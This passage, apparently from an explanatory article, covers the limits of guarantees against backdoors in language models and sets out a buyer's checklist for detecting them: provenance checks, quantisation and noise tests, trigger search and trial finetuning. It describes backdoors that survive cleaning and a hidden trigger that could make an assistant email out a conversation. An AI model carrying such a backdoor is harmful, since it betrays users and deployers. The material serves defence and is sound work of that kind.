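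Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, including any that happen to set off the backdoor. Each pair of queries then gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure three times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is at most

$$3(0.02)^2-2(0.02)^3\approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12%, whatever the attacker did to the model. The paper extends the idea to correct answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and to functions that a small number of simple wave patterns mostly describe.

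The guarantee thus requires a model that is right on most random inputs and a task with a known mathematical structure. Nobody has found such a structure for deciding how a chatbot should answer a request. For instance, adding random text to a question and subtracting the answers has no useful meaning. A buyer of a language model can gather evidence that particular kinds of backdoor are absent, but no current method guarantees that the model has none.

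### What a buyer can check

Since a backdoor may be impossible to find, a checkpoint's origin matters more than any test. A buyer should download the checkpoint from its original developer where possible and compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the published one. This rules out tampering by third parties but not by the developer.

Before finetuning, the buyer can do the following:

1. Compare the checkpoint's general abilities with those of the official model it claims to be or to derive from. FAB lowered the mathematics score of Llama-3.2-3B from 68.5% to 56.4%. A good score proves little, however, because Gloaguen and colleagues also made a FAB model that was better than its source at Galician, the language they had chosen to improve.
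2. Run safety tests on the checkpoint, on a 4-bit copy and on copies with several levels of random noise in the weights. Do the same with a trusted model, because quantisation and noise can also harm a clean one.
3. Search for trigger words if the model is of the BERT type, and test any language model on similar texts of very different lengths.
4. Finetune a copy for a few hundred steps with the settings planned for the real run, then repeat the safety tests. Gloaguen and colleagues found that planted behaviour usually appeared within that time.

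As a control for the trial run, the buyer should finetune a trusted source model on the same data. If the suspect model gets much worse than the control, the checkpoint is the likely cause.

After the real finetuning, the buyer should repeat the tests on the finished model and any quantised version that will go into the product. Since MetaBackdoor left accuracy on news articles unchanged, the tests should go beyond the new task to include long conversations, harmful requests, and harmless questions whose answers might contain advertising or needless refusals.

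If a test reveals a backdoor, switching to another source model is usually safer than trying to clean this one. A buyer with no alternative can remove the known trigger's effect, but should then check the model's accuracy. The buyer should also finetune the cleaned model again on ordinary data and retest it, because backdoors returned after this kind of finetuning in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The finished product should also limit the damage from triggers that nobody found. For example, a bank's assistant that needs a person's approval to send email can't email a customer's conversation to someone by itself, even if a long chat sets off a hidden command.
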